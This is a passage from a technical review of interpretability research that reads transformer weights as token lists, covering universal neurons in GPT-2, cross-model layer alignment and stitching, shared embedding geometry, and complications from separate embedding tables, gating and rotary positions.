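One can sort neurons into these families by the distribution of their scores over the vocabulary, without reading any tokens. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but the scores are skewed upwards for prediction neurons and downwards for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance because they change the scores of most tokens.

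A list of top tokens would reliably reveal only prediction neurons. A suppression neuron's theme appears in its lowest-ranked tokens, and the top tokens of the partition neuron above would begin with a space but have no common topic.

The order in which the neuron families appear across the layers recurs much more reliably than individual neurons do. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons suddenly become much more common at the end. A general description of what late layers do can therefore carry over to another training run even if a catalogue of their neurons can't. The late increase in suppression neurons also qualifies Geva and colleagues' conclusion that feed-forward layers mostly promote tokens.

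With suppression neurons, too, a correct reading of the value vector can give the wrong idea of when the neuron fires. A neuron that suppresses years is much more active when the next token is a year, though someone who saw only its value list might expect it to fire where a year would be out of place. The researchers think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated guess.

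Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to the non-universal neurons, which they say had a minimal effect. If they zeroed all the non-universal neurons, GPT-2 base would hardly need about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. They may instead have used a smaller control group. The size of the difference is doubtful until someone repeats the comparison.

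Removing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer, which fits with other findings. The original study found that many universal neurons in the first two layers each respond to one particular word or word fragment, in effect extending the token's embedding. McDougall and colleagues likewise found that GPT-2 base relies on the output of its first feed-forward layer more than on the raw embedding. Damage to these neurons would therefore affect the representation of the text that every later layer receives.

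### Aligning the layers of two BERT models

Correlated activations show that two neurons respond to the same text, but not whether their token projections match. Dar and colleagues tested token projections across training runs with MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models trained from different seeds. BERT is a language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

They projected the weight vectors of each model with that model's own embedding matrix, which gave every vector one score per token. They then calculated the correlation between the scores of each vector in model A and each vector in model B. For layer *i* of A and layer *j* of B, the similarity was

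> S(*i*, *j*) = average of |correlation(*v*E_A, *u*E_B)| over all vectors *v* in layer *i* and *u* in layer *j*

They took absolute values because two models might encode the same information in opposite directions. Finally, they used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, to match each layer of A with a different layer of B in the way that maximized the total similarity. They did this separately for the feed-forward keys and values and for the four types of attention weight.

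For every type of weight, each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. Matching twelve layers at random would pair only one with its counterpart on average. When Dar and colleagues compared the raw weights without projecting them, the matching looked random.

The failure of the raw weights is expected, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Suppose we copy the four-word model and rotate all the copy's vectors by 90 degrees. "Cat" moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the value vector (2, −1) moves to (1, 2). The original and rotated value vectors have a dot product of 0, so they look unrelated. But scoring each one with its own model's embeddings gives the same results: 2 for "cat", 1.7 for "dog", −1 for "tax" and −0.7 for "law".

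The experiment is good evidence that embedding space provides common coordinates for different training runs. It is much weaker evidence that individual readings carry over, because S averages over all pairs of vectors in two layers. The layers could match because they favour the same broad types of token, even if no vector in one model closely matched any vector in the other. One could test this by finding each vector's closest match in the other model and checking how often the two have the same theme.

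### Passing hidden states from medium to base

If two models share embedding space, it should be possible to translate a hidden state from one into the other without any training. Dar and colleagues tried this with a kernel built from the two embedding matrices:

> K = E_A E_B⁺

Multiplying a hidden state *x* from model A by E_A gives its token scores, and multiplying those scores by E_B⁺, the pseudo-inverse of E_B, gives a vector for model B. With K = E_A E_B⁺, *x*K is the vector in B whose token scores are closest to those of *x* in total squared error. The pseudo-inverse is a better choice than the transpose here because nobody has to read a short list of tokens.

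In the experiment, model A was pretrained GPT-2 medium. Model B was the GPT-2 base whose top three layers Dar and colleagues had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In what they call stitching, they ran GPT-2 medium up to some layer, multiplied its hidden states by K to reduce them from 1,024 coordinates to 768, and passed the results to the three fine-tuned layers.

The paper's general description reverses the roles of the models by putting the representations of a fine-tuned classifier into a model that was only pretrained. The description of the experiment is clear, though. The fine-tuned layers came from base and didn't change, and K translated only the hidden states.

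Three of 11 runs (30% of cases, according to the paper's introduction) were significantly more accurate than guessing, which gives 50% on IMDB. Those three reached about 70% when Dar and colleagues took the hidden states from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. The kernel contains no random numbers, so the differences between runs presumably came from the fine-tuning of GPT-2 base.

Any success here is impressive, since the two models have different widths and nobody trained them to work together. But the other eight runs failed, so sharing a vocabulary doesn't guarantee that two models share a usable representation. A useful control would shuffle the tokens in one embedding matrix before computing K, so that the kernel connects "July" in one model to some unrelated word in the other. If the stitched classifiers still sometimes reached 70%, the correspondence between tokens couldn't be the reason.

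Stitching is also only indirect evidence for token lists, because it uses all 50,257 scores of a hidden state. The fine-tuned layers could use information in those scores that a person reading the top 50 tokens would not notice.

### Why the embeddings of related models line up

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) offer some explanation of why translation between sizes is possible. They took the same 20,000 tokens from each model in a family, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and measured how well these similarities correlated between models. This works for models of any width because it compares angles between tokens, not coordinates.

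The correlations were high among the GPT-2 sizes, so if "Marie" is close to "Anne" in base, it is probably close in large too. Lee and colleagues assume that models in the same family were trained on much the same data, but they couldn't confirm this.

They also developed a translation method similar to stitching. It fits a linear map that sends each token's output embedding in one model as close as possible to the same token's embedding in the other. In Dar and colleagues' notation, the two maps are:

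| Method | Map from model A to model B | What it tries to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues | E_A E_Bᵀ (E_B E_Bᵀ)⁻¹ | the hidden state's token scores |
| Lee and colleagues | (E_A E_Aᵀ)⁻¹ E_A E_Bᵀ | the position of each token's embedding |

The two maps would be identical if one embedding matrix were an exact rotation of the other. Lee and colleagues used their map to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. They report that the transferred vectors work in models of a different width, including for reducing toxicity in GPT-2.

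This shared geometry makes the similar lists from base, medium and large less surprising. A vector that points towards "Marie" in any of these models will probably also give "Anne" a high score. Two heads from models of different sizes might therefore have similar lists because they share one strong association, and the other tokens on the lists have embeddings similar to those of the associated token.

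The effect should be stronger for some themes than others. For each token, Lee and colleagues counted how many directions it took to account for 95% of the variation among its 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, the count was 508 for "56", 577 for "police" and 588 for "2018", compared with about 605 for a random vector. Tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours with related meanings, such as other numbers, police forces or years, while tokens with high counts, such as the fragment "oit" with 635, had neighbours with little in common. Matching lists of numbers or years in two sizes of GPT-2 are therefore weaker evidence than matching lists of word fragments.

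### Separate input and output tables

Unlike GPT-2, Pythia and the larger Llama 3 models have separate embedding tables for input and output. This makes little difference to a feed-forward value, which one can still project with the output table. But projecting a key with each table gives two lists of tokens. The input table shows which tokens activate the neuron if the stream still resembles the token the model has just read, and the output table shows which predictions activate it. In principle, the two lists could settle whether the months neuron responds to a month that has just appeared or to one that is about to appear, which GPT-2's single list leaves open.

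Which table to use depends on the layer, because the stream gradually changes from representing the input to representing a prediction. A query-key matrix takes two stream vectors as input, so there are four ways to project it.

The evidence that readings of values carry over to other models is encouraging. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* repeats its analysis of scores by depth on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and finds largely the same rise of prediction neurons, followed by suppression neurons in later layers. Pythia uses separate tables for input and output embeddings, so GPT-2's shared table doesn't explain the pattern. The analysis compares the shape of the score distributions, but doesn't test whether the tokens have a common theme.

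Avrahamy and colleagues chose which layers to test ROTATE on based on each model's token tables. Gemma 2 uses the same table for input and output, so they tested an early layer and a later one. Llama 3.1 has separate tables, so they tested layers 18 and 22, where they expected the residual stream to be closest to the output table. In additional tests on early, middle and late layers of both models, ROTATE always scored above chance, but its advantage was greatest in the middle and late layers.

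Having separate input and output tables also affects comparisons between sizes. In the Llama 3 models with separate tables, Lee and colleagues found that the angles between tokens were similar across sizes in the output tables but not in the input tables. The correlations were also low between sizes of Gemma 2, which uses one table for both. Yet when they rebuilt each token's embedding from its ten nearest neighbours, the weights on those neighbours were similar across sizes even in these cases. Short token lists may therefore carry over better than one would expect from the overall geometry, because they depend mostly on which tokens are neighbours.

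### Gated feed-forward layers

Many current models use gated feed-forward layers, as Zhang and colleagues note. A neuron then has a gate vector *g* as well as a key and a value, and it adds this to the stream:

> *f*(*x*·*g*) (*x*·*k*) *v*

Each neuron now has two conditions to read instead of one, and it contributes strongly only if both products are large. If the factor *x*·*k* is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the value's list.

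In addition, changing the signs of both *k* and *v* reverses both lists without changing the neuron's output. Which end comes first is therefore arbitrary, as it is for the value and output subheads of an attention head. GPT-2's neurons don't have this problem, because the function *f* acts directly on *x*·*k*.

Gating would complicate Dar and colleagues' count of neurons whose key and value share at least 15% of their top 100 tokens. In a gated model, a neuron that responds to months and promotes them might have months at the top of one list and the bottom of the other. One would have to compare both ends of the lists and decide how to treat the gate.

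### Rotary positions

Zhang and colleagues also point out that current models typically use rotary position embeddings. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream before the first layer, but these models rotate the queries and keys inside each attention head by an amount that depends on position. For two tokens *d* positions apart, the attention score becomes

> *x*W_Q R_*d* W_Kᵀ*y*ᵀ

where R_*d* is the rotation for that distance. The head no longer has a single query-key matrix, because the matrix in the middle changes with *d*. Projecting W_QW_Kᵀ, as one would for GPT-2, gives the preferences of a token for others at distance zero. A head might match names with names a few words back and have quite different preferences further away, so one would need lists for several distances.

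In models with rotary positions, the planes spanned by pairs of query or key columns might be better units to read than GPT-2's query and key subheads. In GPT-2, one can mix the 64 query columns of a head in any invertible way and compensate in the key columns. With rotary positions, one can only mix columns within a pair, because each pair rotates at a different speed. This fixes the plane each pair spans, though the individual columns are still arbitrary.

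### Nonlinear output steps

If *h* is the small nonlinear network in BERT's output step, adding a value vector *v* to the final stream changes the token scores by

> *h*(*x* + *v*)E − *h*(*x*)E

which depends on *x*. The same value can therefore promote different tokens in different texts, even in the last layer and with LayerNorm left out.

Dar and colleagues take the alignment of the BERT models as a sign that the problem is manageable. That seems reasonable for comparing whole layers, since a distortion could affect both models in similar ways and the layers would still match. But the alignment doesn't show that a person could trust the top tokens of a single BERT neuron.

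### Plain token lists in newer models

Most of the positive results on Llama and Gemma come from methods that do more than rank a weight's top tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues got chance-level results on Gemma 2 by ranking tokens alone, but this is weak evidence against short lists of top tokens, since most of the tokens they used came from far down the ranking. Yang and colleagues' toxicity study is a fairer comparison. It found far fewer neurons with a toxic word in their top ten tokens in Llama and Gemma than in GPT-2 medium.

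That difference may arise because the newer models saw less toxic text, spread the same words over more neurons, or stored them in directions that a single neuron's list doesn't show. The decoding method may also work less well on these models, since the tuned lens results show that the logit lens fails on some models other than GPT-2 even for hidden states. One could separate these causes by repeating the count with a harmless topic such as months, using both ends of each list and, where a model has two tables, the output table for the values.
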